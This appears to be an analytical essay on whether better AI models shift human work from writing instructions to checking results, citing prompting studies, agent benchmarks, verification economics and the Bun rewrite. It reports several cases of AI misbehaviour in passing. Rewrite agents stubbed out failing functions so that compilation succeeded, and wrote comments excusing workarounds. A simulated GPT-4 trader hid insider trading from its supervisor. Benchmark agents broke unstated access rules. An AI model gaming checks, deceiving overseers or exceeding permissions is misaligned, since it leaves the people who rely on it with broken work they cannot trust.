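Jahani and colleagues also ran an experiment in December 2023, when image generators were much worse than they are now. They showed each participant one of 15 pictures and asked for prompts that would make an AI reproduce it. Participants had 25 minutes and had to try at least ten times. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 first rewrote each prompt without telling the participant. Software then scored how closely the 1,893 participants' images matched the originals.

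People with DALL-E 3 got about a fifth of a standard deviation closer to the target picture. They also wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer, and the difference grew from one attempt to the next. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups, which suggests that the extra words weren't padding.

The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. This produced 51 per cent of the improvement, so the other 49 per cent came from people changing their prompts. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better on DALL-E 2 than prompts written for DALL-E 2, apparently because the worse model couldn't use the extra detail.

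When GPT-4 automatically rewrote people's prompts, the gain from DALL-E 3 shrank by 58 per cent. GPT-4 received the prompt but not the target picture, so it couldn't tell which details were missing, as a person looking at the picture could. It often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the prompt's meaning.

This is good evidence that people adapt to a better model, but the task gave them an unusually strong reason to write more. Every detail of the picture counted, and participants could triple their $4 fee by finishing in the top fifth, so they had no reason to stop at an adequate copy. The time limit and the ten compulsory attempts also left them little room to spend less time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people write longer prompts than that they work more hours.

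### Telling the model how to work

Much of the early advice about prompting concerned method, such as including worked examples or telling the model to reason step by step. According to *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), adding examples gave double-digit average gains with the older models GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, but with GPT-4o the gains shrank or turned negative. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) argues that detailed rules about how to reason can hinder a model that already reasons well, much as written steps can hinder an expert. A prompt that suited GPT-4o may therefore be a poor one for GPT-5.

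People can stop supplying instructions of this sort because the system can work them out from what it already has, as FORTRAN's compiler did with index registers. Better models have made slower progress in working out what the buyer wants.

### What models guess correctly

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of these requirements, and the researchers checked the results against all 20.

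In 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did best, reaching that rate in 44.7 per cent of cases, about a fifth more than the open model Llama 3.3. Better models therefore needed less instruction, but the difference was modest.

The type of requirement mattered far more. Models guessed 70.7 per cent of format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent of requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A model translating the pressure washer manual would probably keep the numbered steps without a reminder, but it would be less likely to guess that one machine in the range needs an extra warning.

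Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from real developers' prompts, and the models met 65.2 per cent of those requirements without being told to. Developers could apparently have left out much of what they wrote, but it is hard to know which parts, especially since they change from one version of a model to the next.

A newer model can be better on average and still need an instruction that the old one didn't. When a developer moved to a newer version, compliance with unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20 per cent as compliance with stated ones. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim.

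Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem either. As the number of requirements in a prompt rose from one to 19, the models followed each of them less reliably, and accuracy fell by as much as 19 per cent. In the same study, software that tests which requirements a prompt needs to state got better results. Its prompts were 43 per cent shorter because it left out requirements the model met anyway. Newer models probably cope better with long lists, but a buyer who uses this method still has to know all the requirements to test them.

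### Guessing instead of asking

When a prompt leaves something out, an AI model can either ask about it or guess.

Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the job and what the finished document should look like. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, mostly because it struggled to work out the context. The researchers didn't give the shorter prompts to professionals, who might have struggled as well.

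*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that a model often gives consistent results even when its instructions are vague, so a buyer can't rely on running a request several times to reveal what needs clarifying. One of the paper's programming tasks asks for the largest value in a list that contains whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the task's hidden tests required the largest *whole* number.

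Richter and Papadakis kept asking for new programs until one behaved differently or they reached a limit, which depended on how sure they wanted to be. For example, 29 programs in a row that behave identically give 95 per cent confidence that a different reading would turn up less than one time in ten.

Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on three sets of programming problems, and counted a reading of a problem as wrong if the resulting program failed the hidden tests. The models settled on a single wrong reading in about 3 per cent of the problems in one set, 11 per cent in another and 32 per cent in the third, although researchers generally regard all three sets as well specified. When Richter and Papadakis made the descriptions worse on purpose, the rate rose by a factor of up to 5.5, and in one set it passed 50 per cent. A human programmer might well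 have read the request about the list in the same way, but might also have asked about it.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models ask for missing information. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing that each one was about, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". Five open models asked for the missing information, or declined to answer, 33.7 per cent of the time. When the models did answer, they were wrong 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for the full questions.

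Only 5.7 per cent of the answers to the incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing, so users had little warning. Sadi and colleagues had told the models to answer accurately and concisely and had kept their reasoning to a minimum. Both choices may have discouraged the models from asking questions.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test of agents. It has seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions on a folder or producing a sales report. One version is complete, and each of the other six has a goal, context, or rules about what the agent may do that are either vague or missing. The study tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6 and two of DeepSeek V4, with four *harnesses*, the software that passes information to a model and runs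 its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Finished it and kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Vague rules | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The bottom rows should worry a buyer most, because an agent that doesn't know the rules finishes as often as ever and may have opened a file it had no permission to read. When an agent doesn't know the goal, it usually fails to finish, and somebody notices. The zero is not so surprising, because Huang and colleagues scored agents against rules that nobody had told them and supplied tools that made those rules easy to break. Still, the test fairly represents what can happen when an employer forgets to tell an agent that the payroll folder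 is off limits.

Of the five models, the two versions of GPT-5.6 scored highest when the instructions were complete, but lowest on average when something was vague or missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with complete instructions and first when the goal was missing. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model with a higher score on ordinary benchmarks will need a shorter brief.

Agents seldom asked for help. They did so in about one run in ten with three of the harnesses and about one in four with the fourth. Nobody answered them in the test, but Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by substituting the results that the same agent got with complete instructions. Answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when rules were missing, because agents hardly ever asked about rules.

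None of these five models is among the current leaders. Epoch's staff tested the leading models on work that required them to find their own context, and would have sent back everything the models produced. But that test didn't separate poor instructions from other causes of failure.

Developers can train agents to ask more questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method for this. An agent trained with it asked a question on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether it needed to ask on about 84 per cent of clear and vague instructions combined. The low rates elsewhere are therefore probably due more to how developers have trained their models than to any limit on what models can do.

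A question from the agent also saves the buyer the harder part of the work, which is realising that the model needs the dealer's name for the spray lance. Somebody still has to type the name, but that takes a few seconds.

### Where the missing information is

Agents coped much better with less instruction in the earlier experiment on five programming tasks. Cutting the specification to a bare user story hardly lowered their success rate, probably because they could find what they needed in the code.

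Huang and colleagues, by contrast, removed information from the tools' descriptions and replies as well as from the request, so an agent could search for a long time and still not find it. Agents used the most tokens when the context was vague, about 181,000 per run compared with 107,000 with complete instructions, probably because they were comparing possible sources.

How much instruction a better model saves therefore depends on where the missing information is. If nearly every buyer would want the same thing, the model can learn it in training. If the information is in a file, a capable agent can look it up, though this takes some computing. If only the sales manager knows it, someone has to ask, whichever model the firm uses.

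*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) similarly argues that larger models alone can't close the gap between what users say and what they mean. It proposes a second AI system that makes vague requests explicit, following guidelines it has drawn from earlier conversations. GPT-4 may have done so badly at rewriting the picture prompts because it had no such evidence of what the user wanted.

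### From thirteen rounds to one prompt

Serious users of AI have started to give it instructions less often, at least for some jobs. Anthropic's June 2026 report on the use of its Claude models compares ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post or article took at least 13 exchanges between the user and Claude. The median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

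Better models explain only part of why Claude Code has more freedom to make decisions than chat and Cowork. Claude Code sessions used Anthropic's strongest class of model 54 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for chat and Cowork. But among sessions that used the same class of model, Claude Code still had more freedom. Across all kinds of output, about two-thirds of the difference came from people handing over more of the *same* tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

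One prompt isn't necessarily less work than 13, since a single long prompt may take an hour to write and 13 short ones may take ten minutes. Some of the 13 prompts will also have been corrections to a draft, which involve checking as well as specifying. Claude Code's users are often programmers, who may be more willing to accept the first draft of a blog post, or may keep notes about their style where the agent can read them.

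Giving a model all its instructions in one prompt works better than giving them in pieces, or at least it used to. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and fed them to 15 models one at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent compared with giving the whole instruction at once. The models guessed at the missing parts early on, proposed a solution, and then relied on it even after new information had shown it to be wrong. Correcting a model as it works could therefore cost more than contract theory suggests. The models tested are now old and the users were simulated, so the drop may be a different size for current models and real users.

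People still give coding agents a fair number of instructions during a session. *TraceLab* (2026) recorded an average of more than nine human requests per session, and the busiest 1 per cent of sessions had 137 or more. The agent took about eight steps and used 11 tools per request.

Experienced users don't seem to cut back on conversation either. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced group was more likely to work on a result over several rounds and less likely to hand over a task with one command. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 points when compared within the same narrow tasks.

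Practice may have taught these users to prompt better, which would count as skill, *s*, in Jahani and colleagues' formula. But early adopters differ from later ones, and people who tried Claude and gave up aren't in the sample. Claude itself also judged which conversations had succeeded.

### Instructions kept on file

A short prompt can depend on a lot of earlier writing. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of one example, a multiplayer game with 108,000 lines of code. Vasilopoulos, whose background is mainly in chemistry, built the game part-time in 70 days and had Claude Code write all the code. Over 80 per cent of the 2,801 human prompts were no longer than 100 words.

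The code, however, came with 54 files of instructions and background for the agents, totaling about 26,200 lines, or roughly one line for every four lines of code. Agents received one file of general rules in every session. Other files described specialist agents or explained how a single part of the game worked, and agents read these when they needed them.

Most of the files hold explanations written down after agents kept making the same kind of mistake or Vasilopoulos had to explain something twice. One 283-line file described how the game saves a player's progress. Agents used it in 74 sessions, and none of those sessions produced a bug in the saving system.

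The AI wrote much of this text under human direction. Keeping the files up to date took one to two hours a week, or two to four minutes for each of the project's 283 sessions. That is worthwhile if it saves even one long explanation per session. At least twice, however, agents followed an outdated description in the files and wrote code that conflicted with recent changes.

Vasilopoulos had no similar project without the files for comparison, so the account can't show how much time the files saved. It does show that prompt length is a poor measure of specification effort, because most of the specification was outside the prompts.

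AI suppliers write a large share of the instructions too. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) finds that coding agents can send the model more than 120,000 characters besides the user's prompt. From the earliest version studied to the latest, this total grew nearly eightfold in OpenAI's Codex and more than fourfold in Qwen Code. It more than doubled in Claude Code and grew by about 40 per cent in Gemini CLI, but shrank by almost a quarter in OpenCode.

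Much of this text describes tools the agent can use, so some of the growth reflects new features. But suppliers also keep rewriting the rest. Across the five agents, they added about 306,000 characters of instructions and removed 264,000. Better models clearly haven't let most suppliers write shorter instructions. But a supplier does the work once and every customer benefits, as with the tomato that suited the harvester.

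An AI supplier can't write down what only the customer knows. In August 2025, businesses that used Claude through their own software gave it much longer inputs for tasks that called for longer outputs. Across tasks, doubling the input length was associated with only about 30 per cent more output. These businesses paid for every token, so they had a reason to leave out anything the model didn't need. More complex work therefore seems to require disproportionately more background information.

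Programmers can fairly easily give a model the context it needs, because the code is already in one place. A sales strategy for an important customer may depend on what an account manager remembers from a lunch two years ago. A firm that wants an AI model to write the strategy has to get that knowledge into a file first, and a better model won't speed up that step.

### Bigger jobs

People also give better models bigger jobs, so the effort of writing instructions for each job and the total effort can move in opposite directions. For example, an analyst might go from asking a chatbot for 20 small pieces of work a day to giving an agent four large ones. Each job could then take more effort to specify, while the day's total falls.

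| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per day | 20 | 4 |
| Human work replaced by each job | 15 minutes | 5 hours |
| Instruction per job | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Instruction per hour of work replaced | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total instruction per day | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |

The agent needs less than half as much instruction for a given amount of work. But the analyst spends more than seven times as long on each brief, and 50% more time on instructions over the whole day. The table can therefore be used to argue that better AI needs less instruction or that it needs more, depending on which measure is chosen.

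Jahani and colleagues' formula gives a similar pattern. If a job is worth ten times as much, *k*, the cost of a unit of effort relative to the job's value, falls from 0.1 to 0.01. At a capacity of 1, the best effort then rises from 2.3 to 4.6, so the user should spend twice as long on the prompt.

Anthropic's June report has some evidence that people give more instruction for more valuable work. It sorted work-related chat and Cowork conversations by the usual pay for the occupation that does such tasks. Users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations in the best-paid third as in the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each reply, so people weren't less involved where Claude wrote more. However, this compares different tasks at one time and doesn't follow the same people as their models improve.

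Not everyone is giving AI bigger tasks, either. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the time a person would have needed to do the average task on Claude's chat service fell by about two minutes, according to the *Learning curves* report. Many new users were asking casual questions about sport or shopping, while programmers were moving their work to other Anthropic products.

The total time spent on instructions depends on how much extra work people find for the AI. If the analyst had only two large jobs a day, instructions would take 30 minutes instead of 40, even though the agent would replace twice as much human work as the chatbot did.

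## Does human work move to specifying or to checking?

The analyst who gives an agent four large jobs a day spends an hour writing the instructions. The agent's output replaces 20 hours of human work, and someone has to check it. In GDPval, reviewing a result took 27 per cent as long as doing the task. At that rate, checking would take the analyst more than five hours a day.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, is the fullest statement of this rival view. It argues that once agents can do most work cheaply, the scarce input is people's capacity to verify the results.

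### Two cost curves

The model compares two costs for every task. The cost of automating it is

complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

where knowledge includes both public information and data that a firm keeps to itself. The cost of verifying the result is

expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years. Good experts can often tell from experience how something will turn out, without waiting.

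Using an agent saves a firm money if automating the task costs less than a worker's wage. The firm can afford to check the result if checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. These two conditions sort tasks into four zones.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is cheaper | *Safe industrial zone*: agents do the work and people check it | *Runaway risk zone*: agents do the work and nobody checks it properly |
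| A person is cheaper | *Human artisan zone*: people do work that others can check | *Pure tacit zone*: people do work that others can't affordably check |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from the right-hand column to the left. The pressure washer firm's manual is in the safe zone as long as the firm is willing to pay for twelve hours of checking. A five-year plan for the German market is probably in the runaway risk zone, because an AI model can write one for a few euros but the managers won't know for five years whether it was right.

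Counting the whole wait as a cost is a strong assumption, since nobody pays a reviewer to wait five years to see how a plan turns out. Catalini and colleagues justify it by saying that whoever approves the plan is responsible for it all that time and will want to be paid for the risk.

### When skipping the check pays

Firms may use agents in the runaway risk zone anyway, because other people bear some of the harm. Suppose that checking a manual costs €600, and that one unchecked manual in 50 contains a mistake that causes injuries worth €50,000. The expected harm is €1,000 per manual, so a check that catches the mistake is worth its price. But if the injured customers recover only 30 per cent of their losses from the firm, it can expect to pay €300 per manual in compensation, which is €300 less than the check would cost.

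Careful firms then have higher costs than careless ones. Catalini and colleagues expect the careless ones to crowd them out, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. Their measure of the resulting harm is

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × agents' output

where alignment is the degree to which agents do what people intended. If alignment is 90 per cent and people verify 60 per cent of 1,000 units of output, then 40 units are both unchecked and wrong. These units look like real production, and official statistics count them as such, until something fails. The paper therefore recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance, which give firms a reason to spend more on checking.

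A firm could also have a second AI model do the checking, which gets cheaper as the price of computing falls. According to the paper, this creates false confidence, because models trained on similar data tend to miss the same mistakes.

### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any of these quantities. They assume that computing power can grow without limit while human experience can't, and from that assumption they derive a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can check.

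The paper cites other studies for parts of its argument. One found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. The paper takes this as a sign that firms have stopped training the juniors who would later become expert checkers. That may be right, but the figure measures employment, and nobody has yet measured a decline in the ability to check. In another study, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader in a simulation, traded on inside information and hid the reason from its supervisor. This is good evidence that checking agents can be hard, but it doesn't show how much checking costs.

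Under the formula for verification, a loss of expertise can also make checking either more or less expensive, depending on how pay changes with experience. The core model holds wages fixed, so checking becomes more expensive as expertise disappears. In an extension, experts' pay rises faster than their experience. An expert with twice the experience might then take half as long but charge 2.5 times as much per hour, which makes each check 25 per cent more expensive.

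The claim that verification stays scarce is partly true by definition, because the paper counts a check as verification only while it requires human judgement. Once somebody automates a check, the paper counts it as part of the machine's work instead.

The model also counts human time spent on steering and verifying as a single quantity, so it can't show that checking grows at the expense of specifying. In the kind of firm the paper recommends, people set the goals, machines do the work and people check the results. Catalini said in MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) that people will be valued for asking the right questions and making sure the answers are right, which includes both specifying and checking.

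Some of the disagreement is only about the word "specification". When the paper says that firms can safely automate tasks that nobody could afford to specify fully, it means specifying *how* to do them. Nobody can write down a procedure for discovering proofs, but a mathematician who wants a proof still has to specify exactly *what* it should prove.

### Who bothers to check?

In Catalini's model, firms decide how much to check, but in practice the decision often falls to an employee with a deadline. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the answer, or give it to an AI without checking.

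For example, an insurance clerk takes 50 minutes to assess a claim by hand and gets 90 per cent of claims right. An AI model gets 80 per cent right and takes no time. Checking its answer takes the clerk ten minutes, and if they find a mistake, they assess the claim by hand. A wrong decision is as bad for the clerk as 200 minutes of extra work, but as bad for the insurer as 1,000 minutes. The table gives averages per claim, with time and the harm from errors both in minutes.

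| Method | Time spent | Wrong decisions | Cost to the clerk | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 50 | 10% | 70 | 150 |
| AI, unchecked | 0 | 20% | 40 | 200 |
| AI, checked by a clerk who catches 80% of its mistakes | 18 | 5.6% | 29 | 74 |
| AI, checked by a clerk who catches 20% of its mistakes | 12 | 16.4% | 45 | 176 |

The clerk who is good at checking will check, which suits everyone. The clerk who is bad at it does best by accepting whatever the AI produces, because ten minutes of checking isn't worth it for someone who will miss most of the mistakes. The insurer's cost then rises from 150 to 200, even though the clerk is neither being lazy nor overestimating the AI.

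A better AI can make this worse. If the model got only 60 per cent of claims right, the clerk who is weak at checking would still work by hand. Once the model's accuracy passes 65 per cent, the clerk gives it the claims and doesn't check the results. The insurer is then worse off than when the clerk worked by hand, unless accuracy reaches 85 per cent. Huang and colleagues find that a little training in checking can also backfire if it persuades people to stop working by hand before they can check well enough.

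To show how a firm could apply the model, the researchers fitted it to one clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7 per cent of cases, and the AI did so in 36.8 per cent. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts in only 39.5 per cent of cases. The researchers calculated that the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the AI's mistakes. They present this as an illustration, and results from one clinician can't show how common the problem is.

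The model leaves out instructions, so it assumes that handing over a task takes workers no effort. This omission matters because better instructions can change how hard the results are to check.

### Checks that people write in advance

Suppose it takes three hours to check each new version of a program by hand. Writing a thorough set of tests takes 20 hours, but reading the results then takes only 15 minutes per version. The tests save time from the eighth version on. Over 40 versions, people would spend 120 hours checking by hand. With the tests, they would spend 20 hours writing them and ten hours reading the results. Total human work would fall by three-quarters, and specification would make up two-thirds of what remains.

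Whether people specify or check is therefore partly their own choice. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that software teams should choose to specify, by writing runnable examples of correct behaviour such as "given a list of ten items and a page size of five, the last page contains items six to ten". Without something like this, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with what it infers the code is for.

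Zietsman tested this by planting mistakes in short programs and having AI models review them. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, every time. Zietsman then planted five mistakes that violated only industry conventions. In the first run, comments in the code accidentally stated those conventions, so the reviewer already had a specification. After Zietsman removed the comments, Claude missed one of the five in every review and another in one review out of five.

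A third experiment used four AI reviewers and five new mistakes. The table shows how many of each model's five reviews caught each one.

| What the program got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of hospital diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
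| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel program had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. All five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped figures as the correct international rules. Checking with several models, including Gemini, would have caught this mistake because Gemini had the rule right, but no combination of the four models would have caught the mistake in the diagnosis codes.

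The written examples caught every planted mistake in all three experiments, but Zietsman wrote them knowing what the mistakes were, so that result means little. The reviewers' uneven performance is more informative, even though the experiments used so few programs. Newer models have probably learned more published conventions, but not a rule that exists only in one company's policy.

With tests, too, people still have to do some of the checking. Zietsman lists faults that tests are unlikely to catch, such as a design that works but will be difficult to change, or a failure that happens only when a network is overloaded. The specification can also be wrong, in which case the tests confirm the wrong thing. AI can now draft the examples quickly, but somebody still has to check them. In a BMW study that Zietsman cites, drafting took under five minutes and often saved a developer a full day per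 feature.

### A program that already existed

Some tasks come with a very detailed specification that people wrote years earlier for another purpose. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, supervised by one engineer, and finished in 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account also advertises Anthropic's product.

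The agents could learn what Bun should do from the old code, so nobody had to tell them. Bun also had about 60,000 tests, with over a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked equally well on the new version. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that this made them a conformance suite, a set of tests that any correct version has to pass.

Sumner still had to decide whether to replace the old version in stages or all at once, and whether to follow the old structure closely or use a style more natural to Rust. Sumner chose to do it all at once and stay close to the old structure, so that the team would recognise its own code. Sumner then spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and they turned the results into a written guide. Rust also requires programs to make clear when each piece of memory is no longer needed,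 which the Zig code often left implicit. Agents worked this out from the code, other agents reviewed the answers, and Sumner read them over. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Sumner had to add more instructions once the work began. Agents overwrote one another's changes until Sumner banned certain commands. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, some agents replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones, which technically met the request because it didn't say the functions had to work. Some agents also wrote long comments to excuse poor workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

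Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems. At eight hours a day, that would be nearly 90 hours, compared with three for the translation guide. But much of this time combined checking with specifying. When Sumner found a mistake, the fix was usually to change the instructions that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand, so one check could improve the work of dozens of agents.

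In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objected to relying on the tests. He asked why the old version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to justify accepting a million new lines. He is right that passing the tests doesn't make a program correct. But the aim was mainly to reproduce the old program, and the agents also compared each new file with the original. That makes new mistakes less likely but preserves old ones.

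The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. Evidently no test was big enough to reveal the fault. Other tests were too strict. One required Bun to report an error when a file contained 25,000 nested tables, and the new version failed it because it used memory more efficiently and could read the file.

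The $165,000 doesn't include the years of work that went into the old program and its tests. A firm that wanted a new product like Bun would have to pay for much of that work first. The rewrite is strong evidence that AI can do a very large job cheaply once a detailed specification exists, but much weaker evidence about jobs where people still have to work out what they want.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

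Computer-checked proofs go furthest in moving human work from checking to specifying. A mathematician writes a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a person or an AI model writes a proof. A small program then confirms that every step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is correct.

Ordinary proofs can take a great deal of work to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack equal balls. A panel of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form a computer could check. Much of that effort went into spelling out steps that mathematicians usually skip, and AI models can now do a lot of this work.

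People still have to check the specification, to make sure the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because those can't be negative. A theorem that involves subtraction may therefore be true in Lean but not mean what its author intended. Any claim about "every even prime number greater than 2" is also easy to prove, since there are none. But checking a page of definitions is much less work than checking 300 pages of argument.

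Catalini and colleagues use proofs as an example of work that is easy to verify. Proofs are easy to verify because the theorem defines precisely what counts as success. For most office work, nobody can write such a definition, so someone still has to read the German manual to check it.

### Where developers' time goes

Software developers are the best-studied group, and writing code was never most of their job. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites detailed surveys that put active coding at about 11 to 16 per cent of the working week, or 4.4 to 6.4 hours out of 40. Even an AI that wrote all the code would therefore free less than one working day a week.

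In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on only some of them. They thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), they accepted less than 44 per cent of what the AI wrote and spent 9 per cent of their time cleaning up its code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) suggests that the trial may have been close to a worst case for AI, because the programmers had a close knowledge of their large projects that the AI lacked. The tools are now long out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to be careful with people's estimates of their own time, which most of the newer studies use.

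*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. By the second survey, 82 per cent said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks that hadn't become quicker on average. If these reports are accurate, reviewing now takes up a larger share of the time spent on the six tasks, even if nobody does more of it. Developers also described directing the AI and evaluating its output as a new layer of work. Some said they had become less cautious over time, while others said checking had become a bigger burden.

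Zietsman cites a "DORA 2026 report" on 1,110 Google engineers as evidence that AI use is associated with faster but less stable software delivery, and that the bottleneck has moved to knowing what to write and verifying it. (DORA is Google's research programme on software delivery.) This citation combines two sources. The 1,110 survey answers date from 2025, and Baolin and Harvey sorted them into themes in *Balancing AI tensions*. The link with speed and instability is only a correlation, and it comes from a separate survey, Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025).

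The Google engineers said that the time they saved on writing code often went into checking it and adjusting their prompts. Checking was the more widespread complaint. Baolin and Harvey list it as a problem for all ten uses of AI they examined, but don't include prompting among their main themes. Adjusting a prompt until the code works also isn't quite the same as deciding what to write, so their evidence supports Zietsman's point about verification better than the one about specification.

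In a newer survey, respondents mentioned the effort of specifying and checking about equally often. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), published in November, 21 per cent described the effort of prompting, supplying context and steering agents, and 18 per cent described the effort of verifying output. These figures count the people who mentioned each kind of effort, not the hours they spent on it, so the small difference means little. Among technical users, 51 per cent said that agents had reduced their mental load and 31 per cent said that agents had increased it.

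### New tasks and worse job posts

Outside software, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024. Chatbots saved their users about 3 per cent of their working time and created new tasks for about 8 per cent of workers, including some who didn't use chatbots. The new tasks included writing prompts, reviewing AI output and, for teachers, trying to work out whether pupils had written their own homework. The teachers were checking work that somebody else had given to the AI. The surveys took place before agents were common, so the numbers have probably changed a lot.

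AI can also do some of the specifying, with mixed results. A job post is a specification, since it tells applicants what an employer wants. *Generative AI and Labor Market Matching Efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment on an online job market in which randomly chosen employers could start from an AI-written draft. These employers spent roughly 40 per cent less time writing and were about a fifth more likely to publish a post. But they didn't hire more people, because each post was less likely to lead to a hire.

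There are two likely reasons. The AI-written posts were more generic, so they gave applicants less information about the job. Easier drafting also attracted employers who weren't very serious about hiring and would otherwise have given up halfway through the form. Writing a post by hand had forced employers to think about what they wanted and whether they wanted it enough to spend an hour on it. Applicants then had to read more posts, each with less information, and some applied for jobs that nobody was going to fill.

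### Who gets the work?

People who save time by using AI often create work for others. A developer can produce a huge change to a program in an afternoon that a colleague then has to review. One engineer told Baolin and Harvey that reviewing another person's code is "so much harder than writing it". Surveys can easily miss this extra work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* asked people how many hours their own tools had saved or cost them, so its results exclude time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

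AI also changes which workers are valuable. In Huang and colleagues' model, speed distinguishes workers before AI arrives. Afterwards, a slow worker who is good at spotting mistakes can become more valuable than a fast one who isn't. This could help experienced people who now work more slowly, but it is bad for beginners, who often learn to spot mistakes by making them.

Catalini and colleagues suggest that beginners could instead practise on simulated tasks created by AI. They are more pessimistic about experts. Each correction an expert makes can become training data for a model that needs fewer corrections, and an expert who refuses to help can be undercut by one who agrees. Experts may still be very well paid for several years.

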